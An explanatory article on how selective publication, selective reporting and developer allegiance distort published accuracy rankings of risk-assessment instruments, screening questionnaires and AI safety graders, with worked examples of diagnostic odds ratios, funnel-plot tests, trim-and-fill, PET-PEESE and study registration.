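# How Selective Publication and Developer Affiliation Distort Comparisons of Evaluation Tools

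## What selective publication and developer affiliation do to a ranking

An evaluation tool is any instrument, classifier, grader or test suite used to judge people or AI systems. Hospitals, courts and companies can usually choose among several, and they tend to do so by comparing published accuracy figures. These figures come from validation studies, which check a tool's output against a later outcome or a judgment that researchers already trust. The comparison can mislead even if every figure is honestly reported, because researchers publish good results more readily than poor ones and sometimes validate tools they created. Most evidence on these effects comes from forensic psychology, psychiatry and medicine. There is little evidence for tools that test AI systems.

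Risk-assessment instruments, the better-studied kind of tool, are structured procedures for scoring how likely a person is to commit violence or another offence. Their results inform decisions about detention, leave and release. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, put the number of these instruments at more than 400. With the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20), an assessor works through a list of risk factors, then uses clinical judgment to rate the person's risk as low, moderate or high. Other instruments rely less on judgment. The assessor adds up weighted items and looks up the corresponding probability in a table in the manual.

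A safety evaluation suite is a set of test tasks with a scoring procedure, which developers and buyers use to measure unsafe behaviour in AI systems. One example is *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A group of automated evaluators decides whether each model response breaks the benchmark's rules, and the results feed into a single grade for nontechnical people deciding whether to buy or release the system. Validating a suite like this largely means checking the evaluators' verdicts against careful human ones.

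### From one study to one number

Suppose an assessor rates 100 patients before they are discharged from a secure hospital and judges 49 of them to be higher risk. Researchers then follow the patients, and 30 of the 100 commit a violent offence. These numbers are invented, but a reoffending rate of 30% is realistic. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covers 104 samples, in which 31% of people offended again.

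| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 21 (true positives) | 28 (false positives) |
| Rated low risk | 9 (false negatives) | 42 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool flagged as higher-risk, which is 21 out of 30, or 70%. Specificity is the share of the others whom it left unflagged, which is 42 out of 70, or 60%. The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) combines the two. The odds of being flagged are 21 to 9, or 2.33, among reoffenders and 28 to 42, or 0.67, among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a DOR of 3.5. A DOR of 1 would mean that the tool does not distinguish reoffenders from the others.

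An instrument's three risk levels must be reduced to two to fit a table with two rows. Singh and colleagues counted "moderate" as higher risk in their main analysis, then repeated the analysis with "moderate" counted as low. For an AI grader, the columns are "violating" and "acceptable", as decided by human judges. *AILuminate* aims to minimize what it calls the false-safe rate, which is how often the evaluator passes a response that breaks the rules. In the table above, that rate is 9 out of 30, the complement of sensitivity. *AILuminate* also notes that most models it tests have had safety training and rarely produce violating responses, so the "violating" column, which matters most, is likely to contain the fewest responses.

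Sensitivity and specificity are easier to grasp than the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), but people usually turn to the DOR because often one tool has the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity. *The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of three scans for the spread of ovarian cancer to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound had the best specificity (93%) and the worst sensitivity (69%), while magnetic resonance imaging had a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 95%. The DOR gives a single order, with 31 for ultrasound, 51 for computed tomography and 77 for magnetic resonance imaging. That order is less certain than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the 77 runs from 18 to 340.

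The DOR also has the advantage of not depending on how common the outcome is, but it doesn't show the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A tool that caught 90% of reoffenders while flagging 72% of everybody else would also score 3.5, and no hospital would treat it as interchangeable with the one in the table. A DOR of 3.5 is also not impressive. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) points out that a marker with an odds ratio of 3, which sounds large to an epidemiologist, classifies people very poorly. If it flags 10% of the non-cases, it finds only 25% of the cases.

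A study of 100 people also gives only an imprecise estimate of the DOR. Analysts work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is the square root of 1/21 + 1/9 + 1/28 + 1/42, or about 0.47. The nine false negatives alone account for half of the variance. The 95% confidence interval for the DOR itself runs from 1.4 to 8.7.

Many studies instead report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cutoff, and the area under it equals the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. A tool that performs at chance has an AUC of 0.5. Glas and colleagues show that if the DOR is the same at every cutoff, the AUC and DOR can be calculated from each other, with an AUC of 0.85 corresponding to a DOR of 13 and an AUC of 0.90 to a DOR of 24. By the same formula, a DOR of 3.5 corresponds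 to an AUC of about 0.70.

### Pooling the studies

Analysts usually base rankings on a weighted average of several studies, and the weights depend on what they assume about those studies. Under a fixed-effect model, every study estimates the same true value, and a study with standard error *s* gets the weight 1/*s*². Under a random-effects model, the true value varies between studies because populations, assessors and follow-up times differ. Analysts estimate the variance of those true values, τ², and weight each study by 1/(*s*² + τ²). Adding τ² widens the confidence interval and makes the weights more equal. This gives small studies more influence, which matters if they are the untrustworthy ones.

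The usual measure of disagreement between studies is I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance does not account for. It is calculated from Q, the sum of the squared distances of the studies' results from the pooled value, each weighted by precision. If the results of *k* studies differ only by chance, Q should be about *k* − 1. I² is the amount by which Q exceeds *k* − 1, divided by Q, so ten studies with a Q of 18 have an I² of 50%. When Q is below *k* − 1, analysts set I² to zero.

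Ogonah and colleagues ranked risk assessment tools this way for patients leaving forensic hospitals, with violent reoffending as the outcome. The H10, a subscale of the HCR-20, came first with a pooled AUC of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.79). The second version of the full HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide both reached 0.69, and the Static-99 had 0.64 (0.53 to 0.73). I² was zero for all but the Static-99, where it was 45%. All the intervals overlap, and the H10's estimate comes from three studies. The review included only independent validations with at least 100 patients, so it had already dealt with one of the problems described below. People choosing a tool have to rely on gaps of 0.03 to 0.05, and a small distortion can produce a gap of that size.

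### Studies that never appear

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it gets published. The best-known form is a preference for statistically significant results. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) converted more than a million confidence intervals from medical papers of 1976 to 2019 into z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error). Values between −2 and 2, roughly the non-significant ones, were strikingly scarce. They also gathered 732 z-values from preliminary analyses, which researchers had run before deciding what to pursue, and there values close to zero were the most common. Neither collection consists of validation studies, so this is evidence about medical research in general.

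Suppose a tool has a true DOR of 3.5, whose logarithm is 1.25, and each study of it estimates the log DOR with a standard error of 0.5, about what the 100-patient study above would have. A result is significant at the 5% level if the log DOR exceeds 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98, so if only significant results are published, every published study will report a DOR of at least 2.7.

The threshold lies 0.55 standard errors below the true value, so about 71% of the studies exceed it. Their average exceeds the true value by 0.486 standard errors, which is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold (0.344) divided by the area above it (0.707). Multiplying by the standard error gives 0.24, so the published studies average 1.50 on the log scale, which is 0.24 too high and corresponds to a DOR of about 4.5. A rival tool with a true DOR of 4.0 pools to 4.0 and ranks second, despite being the better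 tool, because its researchers published all their studies.

On the AUC scale, again assuming a constant DOR, the weaker tool has risen from 0.70 to 0.73, above the stronger tool's 0.72. That shift is as large as the gap between first and second place in the ranking by Ogonah and colleagues. Nothing suggests that this error affected their ranking, but a table of pooled AUCs would not reveal it.

Adding more studies filtered in the same way would not remove the bias. Even fifty would only narrow the confidence interval around 4.5. I² would not reveal the problem either, because cutting off the lower tail removes about half of the variance that chance would normally produce, so Q is too small and I² is likely to be zero. Detecting the missing studies requires other tests, such as checking whether small studies report larger effects.

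Smaller studies exaggerate the published average more. With a standard error of 0.3 instead of 0.5, 99% of the studies would be significant and the published average would be barely above 3.5. With a standard error of 0.7, only 43% would be published, and they would average about 6.6. van Zwet and Cator proved that, in general, the relative exaggeration grows as statistical power falls. They also showed that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results miss the true value more often than their nominal 5%. So two equally accurate tools, subject to the same publishing habits, can have very different published averages just because researchers tested one of them in smaller samples.

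No real literature has so sharp a cutoff. Some disappointing studies are published, and an author or editor may care more about whether an AUC looks respectable than about a p-value. The example probably overstates the effect of a typical filter at this study size, but a milder filter shifts the average in the same direction.

### Results missing from studies that do appear

A published study can still omit its poorer results. Selective reporting means showing results for only some of the datasets, metrics or versions that the researchers tried. The clearest evidence for it comes from studies of a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9). People who score at or above a cutoff count as positive. The standard cutoff is 10, but researchers can calculate accuracy at any cutoff and choose which results to publish.

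Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues (2014), in *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)*, describe a 2012 meta-analysis in which the pooled sensitivity of the PHQ-9 rose as the cutoff rose. This cannot happen in complete data, because a stricter cutoff can turn a detected case into a missed one but never the reverse. The likely explanation is selective reporting, with the figures for each cutoff coming from a different group of studies, mostly ones in which that cutoff had done well.

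Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much picking the best cutoff inflates accuracy estimates. They combined data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated these participants as the whole population. The best cutoff in this population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from it, found the best cutoff in each sample, and did the same with larger samples.

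In samples of 100, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, although everyone came from the same population. Sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high on average, while specificity hardly changed. In samples of 1,000, sensitivity was 1.8 points too high. Fixing the cutoff at 8 beforehand nearly eliminated the bias. Because the DOR rises steeply with sensitivity, even a 6.4-point error matters. Based on those averages, the DOR is about 19 in the population and about 31 in the samples of 100. Real studies are closer in size to the smaller samples, with a median of 194 participants in the merged set.

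Studies may omit results without any strategic motive. Singh and colleagues found 251 eligible studies of nine violence-risk instruments, but only 31 printed the four counts of the table at the standard cutoffs. A lack of space or a habit of reporting only the AUC could explain much of this. Whatever the reason, readers who want to compare two tools at the same cutoff often cannot do so from the published papers.

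### Studies by people with a stake

Someone who creates a risk-assessment instrument can sell manuals and coding sheets, run training sessions, appear as an expert witness and attract research funding. Singh and colleagues list these, plus recognition and promotion, as reasons why a developer may want a validation study to turn out well. In their data, developers' studies reported a diagnostic odds ratio about twice that of independent studies.

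Such a difference is usually called an allegiance effect, a term from psychotherapy research. Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky wrote about the experimenter's therapeutic allegiance in 1975, and in 1999 Luborsky and other colleagues described researchers' allegiances as a "wild card" in comparisons of treatments. Psychotherapy trials are especially prone to the problem because therapists know which therapy they are delivering. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini extended the question to assessment instruments in 2008. The term does not specify what causes the difference. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* advises against interpreting it as deliberate skewing and treats it as people's ordinary tendency to believe in their own ideas.

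The broadest measurement of it is by Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*. They took 30 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, covering 240 trials, and looked for trials in which an author had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. Within each meta-analysis they divided the odds ratio from those trials by the odds ratio from the rest. A result above 1 means that the therapy did better when someone invested in it was an author. Pooled across the 30, the ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66) under a random-effects model. The fixed-effect model gave nearly the same figure, 1.32, with a much narrower interval of 1.14 to 1.52. (The paper's abstract prints the p-value as 0.30. The 0.030 in the main text is the one that fits the interval.)

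That average is modest, and the results behind it varied widely. I² was 53%, and the ratio was in the opposite direction in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which supplied most of the comparisons, the ratio was 1.07, and chance could easily explain it. The ratio was 2.39 where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, but this estimate is based on six comparisons and has an interval from 1.15 to 4.99.

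Dragioti and colleagues could not calculate a ratio for nine further reviews because every trial in them had an allegiant author. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* similarly found that two of the tools it covered, the ORAS and the OASys, had been validated only by their developers. A reader can still rank such a tool, but has no evidence of how it performs when anyone else uses it.

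### How the distortions combine

Singh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their finding. Developers may get better results by making sure that assessors follow the manual closely, and they may also be unwilling to publish studies in which their instrument does badly. The earlier example shows how hard it is to separate these two effects using published figures.

Suppose first that developers and independent researchers study tools with the same true DOR of 3.5, but developers publish only their significant results while independent researchers publish everything. The developers' papers then average about 4.5 and the independent papers 3.5, a ratio of about 1.3. This looks like an allegiance effect, even though the developers' studies, published and unpublished together, had no better results than the independent ones.

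If the developers' studies really do have a higher DOR, 5.0, about 90% of them are significant, and the published ones average 5.5. The ratio to independent papers, at 3.5, is then about 1.6. Most of that gap comes from better results, because fewer studies are withheld when results are already good. If independent researchers also withhold their non-significant studies, their average rises to 4.5 and the ratio drops to about 1.2, below the true 1.4. Withholding can therefore create a gap between developers and outsiders, widen it or hide part of it, depending on who withholds studies.

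## Finding and detecting validation studies that were not published

Without knowing which studies are missing, it is hard to tell whether developers get better results or just withhold the poor ones. An analyst can search for the missing studies directly or use statistical methods to check the published results for signs that others exist. The direct search takes longer, but it can find results to add to the comparison. The statistical methods can at best suggest that studies are missing or roughly correct for their absence, and several are unreliable when the results are diagnostic odds ratios.

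### Searching outside the journals

The search usually starts with grey literature, meaning theses, government reports, conference papers and other work outside journals. For risk-assessment instruments, good sources are doctoral theses and the evaluations that prison and probation services write for their own use. Doctoral students must submit their theses even if the instrument performed badly, so theses should suffer less from selective publication. A wide search seems to help. *Asymmetric funnel plots and publication bias in meta-analyses*, which covered 28 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, found more lopsided results where the reviewers had searched fewer databases, though this analysis was exploratory and offers only weak support.

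Conference abstracts often contain usable data from studies that have no full paper. *Increasing value in diagnostic research* (Korevaar, 2016) followed up 399 abstracts on diagnostic test accuracy from an eye-research association's annual meetings. It found no full paper for 173 of them, but 141 of those gave a diagnostic odds ratio or the figures needed to calculate one. An analyst could therefore have added most of the missing studies to a meta-analysis, although abstracts give little detail about how the researchers chose their patients or cutoff.

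Trial registries, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, list studies that researchers have announced, ideally before collecting data. An entry usually gives a contact and a planned sample size, so an analyst can ask what became of the study. But registry entries and papers often fail to cite each other. Korevaar, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Publication and reporting of test accuracy studies registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, traced papers from 224 registered accuracy studies. Only 80 of the registry entries cited the paper, and only 129 of the studies had a paper that included the registration number. An analyst who relies on these links alone will count many published studies as unpublished.

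Test manuals are another source, and database searches will miss them. A manual usually describes the sample on which the developers built the instrument and may include later validation samples that never became journal articles. Before using these figures, an analyst needs to know whether the developers also used the sample to choose the items or cutoffs. If they did, the accuracy reported for that sample will be too high. Vendors may hold further results from customers and from their own tests. A request for "any validation evidence" lets the vendor choose which results to share, so it is better to ask for a list of every study the company has run or paid for, and then for the result of each.

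Writing to authors works better for confirming that a study is unpublished than for finding papers. In the eye-research follow-up, authors confirmed this for 119 of the 173 abstracts, but their replies produced only 6 of the 226 papers that Korevaar found. *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research*, which followed up a different kind of study, found 113 of its 867 publications (13%) through a survey of authors. Reviewers can also ask authors for missing data, as Singh and colleagues did for counts left out of papers, but these requests can fail completely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) excluded four papers because their authors, when asked, did not supply enough of the missing statistics.

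Recovered data can be biased too, since researchers with good results may be more willing to reply. It helps if analysts report how many requests for data failed and pool the results both with and without the recovered studies.

### How many studies stay unpublished

Researchers have measured non-publication by starting from a list of studies and searching for the papers years later. Korevaar and colleagues did this with registered studies and with the eye-research abstracts. Korevaar's thesis also cites other groups' follow-ups of abstracts on stroke and dementia. In *Reporting bias in imaging research*, Cherpak, Korevaar and colleagues did the same for a radiology meeting.

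| Studies followed | Share with a full paper | Did higher accuracy predict publication? |
|---|---|---|
| 418 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov | 54% | Not examined |
| 399 ophthalmology abstracts | 57% | No association found |
| 160 stroke abstracts | 76% | No association found |
| 250 dementia abstracts | 39% | Not examined |
| 405 radiology abstracts | 71% | Yes, slightly |

The publication rate for registered studies depends on which ones are included. Only 42% of studies registered before they began led to a published paper, compared with 76% of those registered after completion. People who register a finished study are probably already writing it up, so including these studies inflates the overall rate. Korevaar and colleagues also excluded studies that investigators had withdrawn, suspended or stopped early.

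Non-publication on this scale wastes a lot of work. The unpublished eye-research abstracts covered at least 50,500 participants. But missing studies make the pooled estimate of accuracy too high only if their results influenced whether researchers published them. Otherwise, they make the estimate less precise.

Evidence is mixed on whether studies reporting higher accuracy are more likely to be published. In the eye-research abstracts, the hazard ratio for publication was 1.01 for each unit of log DOR (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.09), where 1 means no association. Publication was weakly associated with higher sensitivity but also with lower AUC, and chance could explain both. In radiology, Cherpak and colleagues found that Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) averaged 0.76 in the abstracts that led to a paper and 0.72 in the others (p = 0.04).

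The radiology difference is statistically significant, but it would have little effect on a pooled result. The average Youden's index across all 287 published and 118 unpublished abstracts is about 0.75, so someone reading only the papers would overestimate it by about 0.01. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, they would get a DOR of 54 instead of 48. A difference that size could still change the order of two closely matched tools.

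Studies with better results are also published sooner. Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016), in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, had completion dates for 471 published studies. Those with a Youden's index above the median took a median of 22 months from the end of recruitment to publication, while the rest took 27. The delay arose before submission, with studies of more accurate tests taking 11 months to be submitted and studies of less accurate tests taking 17. The time from submission to publication did not differ significantly. A review written soon after a new tool comes out may therefore include its better results and miss its poorer ones, while an older tool has had time for both to appear.

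This suggests that authors, rather than journals, do most of the selecting. The replies from investigators in the registry follow-up fit that explanation. Of the 113 who confirmed that their study was unpublished, only four mentioned a rejected manuscript, although most gave no reason.

These follow-ups probably miss some of the selection. A team whose test performed badly may never submit a conference abstract, and follow-ups based on abstracts could not detect that. The follow-ups also cover only medical tests. Researchers often validate risk-assessment instruments on old case files, which they can analyse without registering or announcing anything, so there may be no list of studies to start from. The same is true of most AI evaluations.

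### The funnel plot and Egger's regression

When a search cannot recover the missing studies, analysts look for signs of them in the published ones. A funnel plot has one dot per study, with the result on the horizontal axis and the standard error, which increases downwards, on the vertical axis. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster near the top, so a complete set of studies should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If researchers withhold small studies with poor results, the bottom left corner of the funnel is empty.

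An empty corner in a funnel plot is evidence of a small-study effect, a tendency of smaller studies to show larger effects. Publication bias is one possible cause, but small studies may also have better-trained assessors or a sample in which high-risk people are easier to recognize. Chance alone can make the plot lopsided if it includes only a few studies.

Egger and colleagues introduced a test of the asymmetry in 1997. Let *y* be a study's result and *s* its standard error. The analyst fits the line

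*y*/*s* = *a* + *b* × (1/*s*)

and tests whether *a* differs from zero. Multiplying both sides by *s* gives *y* = *b* + *a* × *s*, which is easier to interpret. The coefficient *a* measures how much the result rises as the standard error rises, and *b* is the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. Begg's test is a relative of this one that checks whether the ranks of the results correlate with the ranks of their variances.

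Both tests assume that results and standard errors are unrelated unless something is wrong with the set of studies. This is nearly true for a difference between two means but false for the DOR.

### Why accurate tools cause false alarms

The standard error of a log DOR is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts in the table. Better accuracy means fewer false positives and false negatives, so their reciprocals are larger. In a study with 100 cases and 100 non-cases, a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 give a DOR of 5.4 and a standard error of 0.31. If both are 0.9, the DOR is 81 and the standard error rises to 0.47, although the study is the same size.

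When accuracy varies between studies, the best results have the largest standard errors and end up at the bottom right of the funnel plot. The plot looks as though small studies with poor results are missing from the bottom left, even though none are.

Twelve invented studies show how strong the effect can be. Six have 60 cases and 60 non-cases, and the other six have 100 of each. Within each set of six, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 in the first study, 0.70 in the second, and so on up to 0.90.

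| Sensitivity and specificity | DOR | Log DOR | Standard error with 60 + 60 people | Standard error with 100 + 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.4 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 5.4 | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 9.0 | 2.20 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | 32 | 3.47 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 4.39 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The small studies have exactly the same results as the large ones, so there is no small-study effect. Egger's regression nevertheless gives *a* = 9.6 with a standard error of 2.7, which is significant at the 1% level.

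In *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005) used simulated meta-analyses and found that Egger's test, Begg's test and a third by Macaskill all gave too many false positives at diagnostic odds ratios typical of diagnostic tests.

The problem is smaller for weak tools. In a study with 100 cases and 100 non-cases, an increase in the DOR from 2 to 6 raises the standard error by only 9%, compared with 53% for an increase from 5.4 to 81. Violence-risk instruments, whose DORs are often in the single digits, are therefore less affected than medical tests or a highly accurate AI grader. They can still be affected because reoffenders are usually a minority, and the standard error then depends mainly on how the tool classifies that small group.

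Reviewers have continued to use Egger's test on diagnostic studies. *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* counted 76 uses of such tests in published reviews. Egger's test accounted for 43 and indicated small-study effects in 16 (37%). The test that Deeks and colleagues designed to replace it indicated them in 1 of 15 uses. Reviewers applied the tests to different sets of studies, so this is not a fair comparison. The difference is consistent with the expectation that Egger's test produces false alarms, but it could also mean that the replacement often misses real publication bias.

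### Deeks's test

The replacement uses a measure of study size that does not depend on the results. For a study with n₁ cases and n₂ non-cases, the effective sample size is

ESS = 4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂).

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the total number of participants when the groups are the same size. It is lower when the groups are unequal, because adding more non-cases does little to make up for a shortage of cases. A study of 40 offenders and 160 non-offenders has 200 participants but an ESS of 128, the same as a study with 64 people in each group.

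The analyst regresses the log DOR on 1/√ESS, weighting each study by its ESS, and tests whether the slope differs from zero. 1/√ESS is proportional to the standard error a study would have if accuracy were the same across studies and the groups were balanced. A positive slope means that smaller studies report higher accuracy. Analysts usually treat a p-value below 0.10 as a warning because the test has low power.

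In the invented set, the ESS is 120 for the small studies and 200 for the large ones, so 1/√ESS is 0.091 and 0.071. The average log DOR is 2.63 in both groups. The slope is therefore zero, and Deeks's test correctly gives no warning.

Now suppose the researchers withhold the three small studies with the lowest accuracy. The remaining three small studies have an average log DOR of 3.55, compared with 2.63 for the large ones. Because the predictor takes only two values, the fitted line passes through both averages. Its slope is the difference between the averages (0.92) divided by the difference in the predictor (0.0206), or about 45. The slope's standard error is about 43, so *t* is 1.03 on seven degrees of freedom and p is about 0.34.

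The researchers have withheld half of the small studies, all from the bottom of the range, yet the test result is far from indicating bias. Withholding these studies raises the pooled DOR under a random-effects model from about 13 to about 18. Egger's test is significant for the remaining nine studies, but it was also significant for all 12, so it cannot distinguish the two situations.

Deeks's test fails here because accuracy varies widely between the studies, and a difference of 0.92 between two small groups is easily within that variation. With four times as many studies of each kind, 36 published and 12 withheld, the same pattern would give a p-value of about 0.03. Deeks and colleagues concluded that all tests of funnel asymmetry have low power when DORs differ between studies, as they normally do for tools used in different populations.

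A common rule is to run these tests only with ten or more studies. Many comparisons of tools have fewer. The H10, which Ogonah and colleagues ranked first, had three. With so few studies, any test result would be close to meaningless, and a non-significant one should not be taken as evidence that no studies are missing.

### Estimating the missing results

Some methods also estimate what the pooled result would be if no studies were missing. One of these is trim-and-fill, which Duval and Tweedie published in 2000 and which tries to restore the symmetry of the funnel plot.

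1. Pool the studies and calculate how far each result lies from the pooled value.
2. Rank these distances from smallest to largest, ignoring their sign, and add up the ranks of the studies that lie to the right. Call the sum T.
3. Estimate the number of missing studies. A common estimator is (4T − *n*(*n* + 1)) / (2*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of studies, rounded to a whole number and set to zero if negative.
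4. Remove that many studies from the far right, pool the rest, and repeat until the estimate stops changing.
5. Put the removed studies back, add a mirror image of each on the left, and pool everything.

The method assumes that the funnel plot would be symmetrical if it included every study, and that the missing studies are the ones with the worst results. If researchers instead withhold studies because the results were not significant, the missing results fall elsewhere in the plot and the correction tends to be too small. Variation between studies can also make the method add studies that never existed.

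Of the nine remaining studies in the example, four lie more than a trivial distance to the right of the pooled value, with ranks 3, 4, 7 and 8. The sum of these ranks, T, is 22, so the formula gives (88 − 90)/17, which is negative. Trim-and-fill therefore adds no studies, although three are missing. It also adds none to the complete set, which is correct.

PET-PEESE combines two regressions. PET (precision-effect test) fits the same line as Egger's regression, *y* = *b* + *a* × *s*, with weights of 1/*s*². Analysts take *b*, the predicted result at a standard error of zero, as the corrected estimate. PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) replaces *s* with *s*² because, if the tool works, large and medium-sized studies nearly all reach significance, and selection inflates only the small ones. The curve should therefore be flat for precise studies and steep for imprecise ones.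 Analysts usually keep the PET estimate unless it is significantly above zero, in which case they use PEESE.

This method assumes that the whole relationship between results and standard errors comes from selection. If the tool really was more accurate in the small studies, the correction removes that difference. With DORs, the correction has the same flaw as Egger's test and can give absurd results. For the complete invented set, in which no study has a DOR below 3.4, PET gives a corrected log DOR of −1.32. That is a DOR of 0.27, which would mean that the tool tends to rate the wrong people as high-risk.

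Using 1/√ESS as the predictor, as in Deeks's test, avoids the false relationship. The corrected DOR for the complete set is then 13.8, which is reasonable. For the nine remaining studies, though, the line has to extend from samples of 120 and 200 people to an infinitely large one. This gives a DOR of 0.6, with a confidence interval so wide that the estimate is useless.

Selection models describe the filter itself. The analyst assumes that true accuracy follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that a study with p-value *p* has a relative chance *w*(*p*) of publication. In a simple version, *w* is 1 for significant results in the expected direction and an unknown δ for all others. The likelihood of a published result *y* is then

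*w*(*p*) × *f*(*y*) / *A*,

where *f* is the normal density with mean μ and variance *s*² + τ², and *A* is the average of *w* over all the results that the study could have had. A computer finds the values of μ, τ² and δ that make the published results most likely.

In the earlier example, withholding the non-significant studies raised the average log DOR from 1.25 to 1.50. An analyst who knows that non-significant studies were withheld can look for the μ that would produce an average of 1.50 after filtering, and so recover the correct value of 1.25.

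In practice, nobody knows the form of the filter. Significance is a reasonable guess for drug trials but a poor one for accuracy studies, most of which, as Korevaar and colleagues point out, have no explicit hypothesis test or p-value. Many accuracy studies would almost certainly reach significance anyway. Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig, in *By how much does publication bias affect the results of systematic reviews*, treated an average DOR of 38 as moderate accuracy in their simulations. If the log DOR had a standard error of 0.5, a study of such a test would have to fall more than five standard errors below the average to become non-significant. A model based on significance would not capture a decision to withhold that study because its AUC was unimpressive. Even if the form of the filter is right, δ is hard to estimate from a handful of non-significant studies, and if there are none, the data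 cannot show whether researchers withheld them or never had any.

Analysts can use model averaging when they don't know which of these corrections to trust. In the Bayesian version, they fit many models, with and without publication bias and with and without variation between studies. The models with publication bias include several selection models as well as PET and PEESE. Analysts weight each model by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data. The final estimate is the weighted average of the models' estimates.

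Averaging the candidate models is better than picking the correction that gives the most convenient answer, but it only helps if at least one candidate is roughly right. With few studies, the weights stay close to the prior probabilities the analyst chose. A bad candidate can also distort the average. Suppose that in the complete invented set, the uncorrected model has a log DOR of 2.57 and a weight of 0.8, and PET has a log DOR of −1.32 and a weight of 0.2. The average is 1.79, which gives a DOR of about 6 instead of 13 even though no studies are missing.

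### When the tests disagree

Two methods of detecting publication bias gave different results in a recent meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which compared how well language models and people persuade others. The meta-analysis is a useful example even though it does not concern the accuracy of a tool, because its set of studies is as small and varied as many in this field. It pooled 12 effects from seven studies and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), with an I² of 76%. Egger's test was significant (p = .018), but trim-and-fill added no studies.

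Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. They attributed the result of Egger's test to the small number of studies and the variation between them, and noted that the funnel plot looked mostly symmetrical except for one small study with a large effect, in which the model had personalized its arguments. This is plausible, because one small study far to the right can tilt a regression line considerably, whereas trim-and-fill just gives it the highest rank, however far away it is. The problem with DORs does not explain the result, because the standard error of a difference in means hardly depends on the size of the difference.

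But finding nothing with trim-and-fill is weak evidence that no studies are missing. The method failed to find three missing studies out of 12 in the invented example, and with an I² of 76% it could easily fail here. Neither method would detect selection in both directions. Researchers might publish studies in which language models clearly beat people or clearly lose to them, because both are interesting, and withhold the dull results in between. The funnel would then stay symmetrical and the average would hardly change, but the results would look more varied than they really are.

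The number of excluded papers is the more telling sign of missing evidence in this meta-analysis. Hölbling and colleagues used data from seven papers and excluded four others for lack of statistics. More than a third of these eleven papers therefore contributed nothing, and no funnel plot can show which way the excluded results pointed.

### Registering studies in advance

If researchers have to register every validation study before collecting data, anyone can list all of a field's planned studies and count those with no published results. Registry entries also show what the researchers originally intended to measure. Korevaar and colleagues compared 153 published studies with registry entries made before the studies were completed, and found clear discrepancies in 49 (32%). Some had changed which patients they included, and others had dropped or swapped outcomes.

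Registration helps less if the entry is vague. In the same comparison, researchers stated in 19 papers that they had fixed the cutoff in advance, but for 15 of these studies they had not registered its value. Choosing the cutoff afterwards can inflate accuracy, as it did with the PHQ-9, so the cutoff is one of the details readers would most want to check.

Few researchers register accuracy studies. Since 2005, the main association of medical journal editors has required registration of clinical trials, but not of test accuracy studies. *Infrequent and incomplete registration of test accuracy studies* (Korevaar, Bossuyt and Hooft, 2014) examined studies in higher-impact journals and found that only 1 in 22 had registered the published primary outcome before completion. Korevaar's thesis reports that 15% of the 351 studies were registered.

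Some evidence from trials of medical devices suggests that requiring researchers to register studies and report results works. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covered 165 trials that supported the US approval of high-risk cardiovascular devices, before and after a law strengthened these requirements. Researchers published 58% of the earlier trials and 85% of the later ones. The share with results in the registry rose from 15% to 84%, which may matter more because an analyst can use those results without waiting for a paper. Other changes over the same years may have contributed to these increases.

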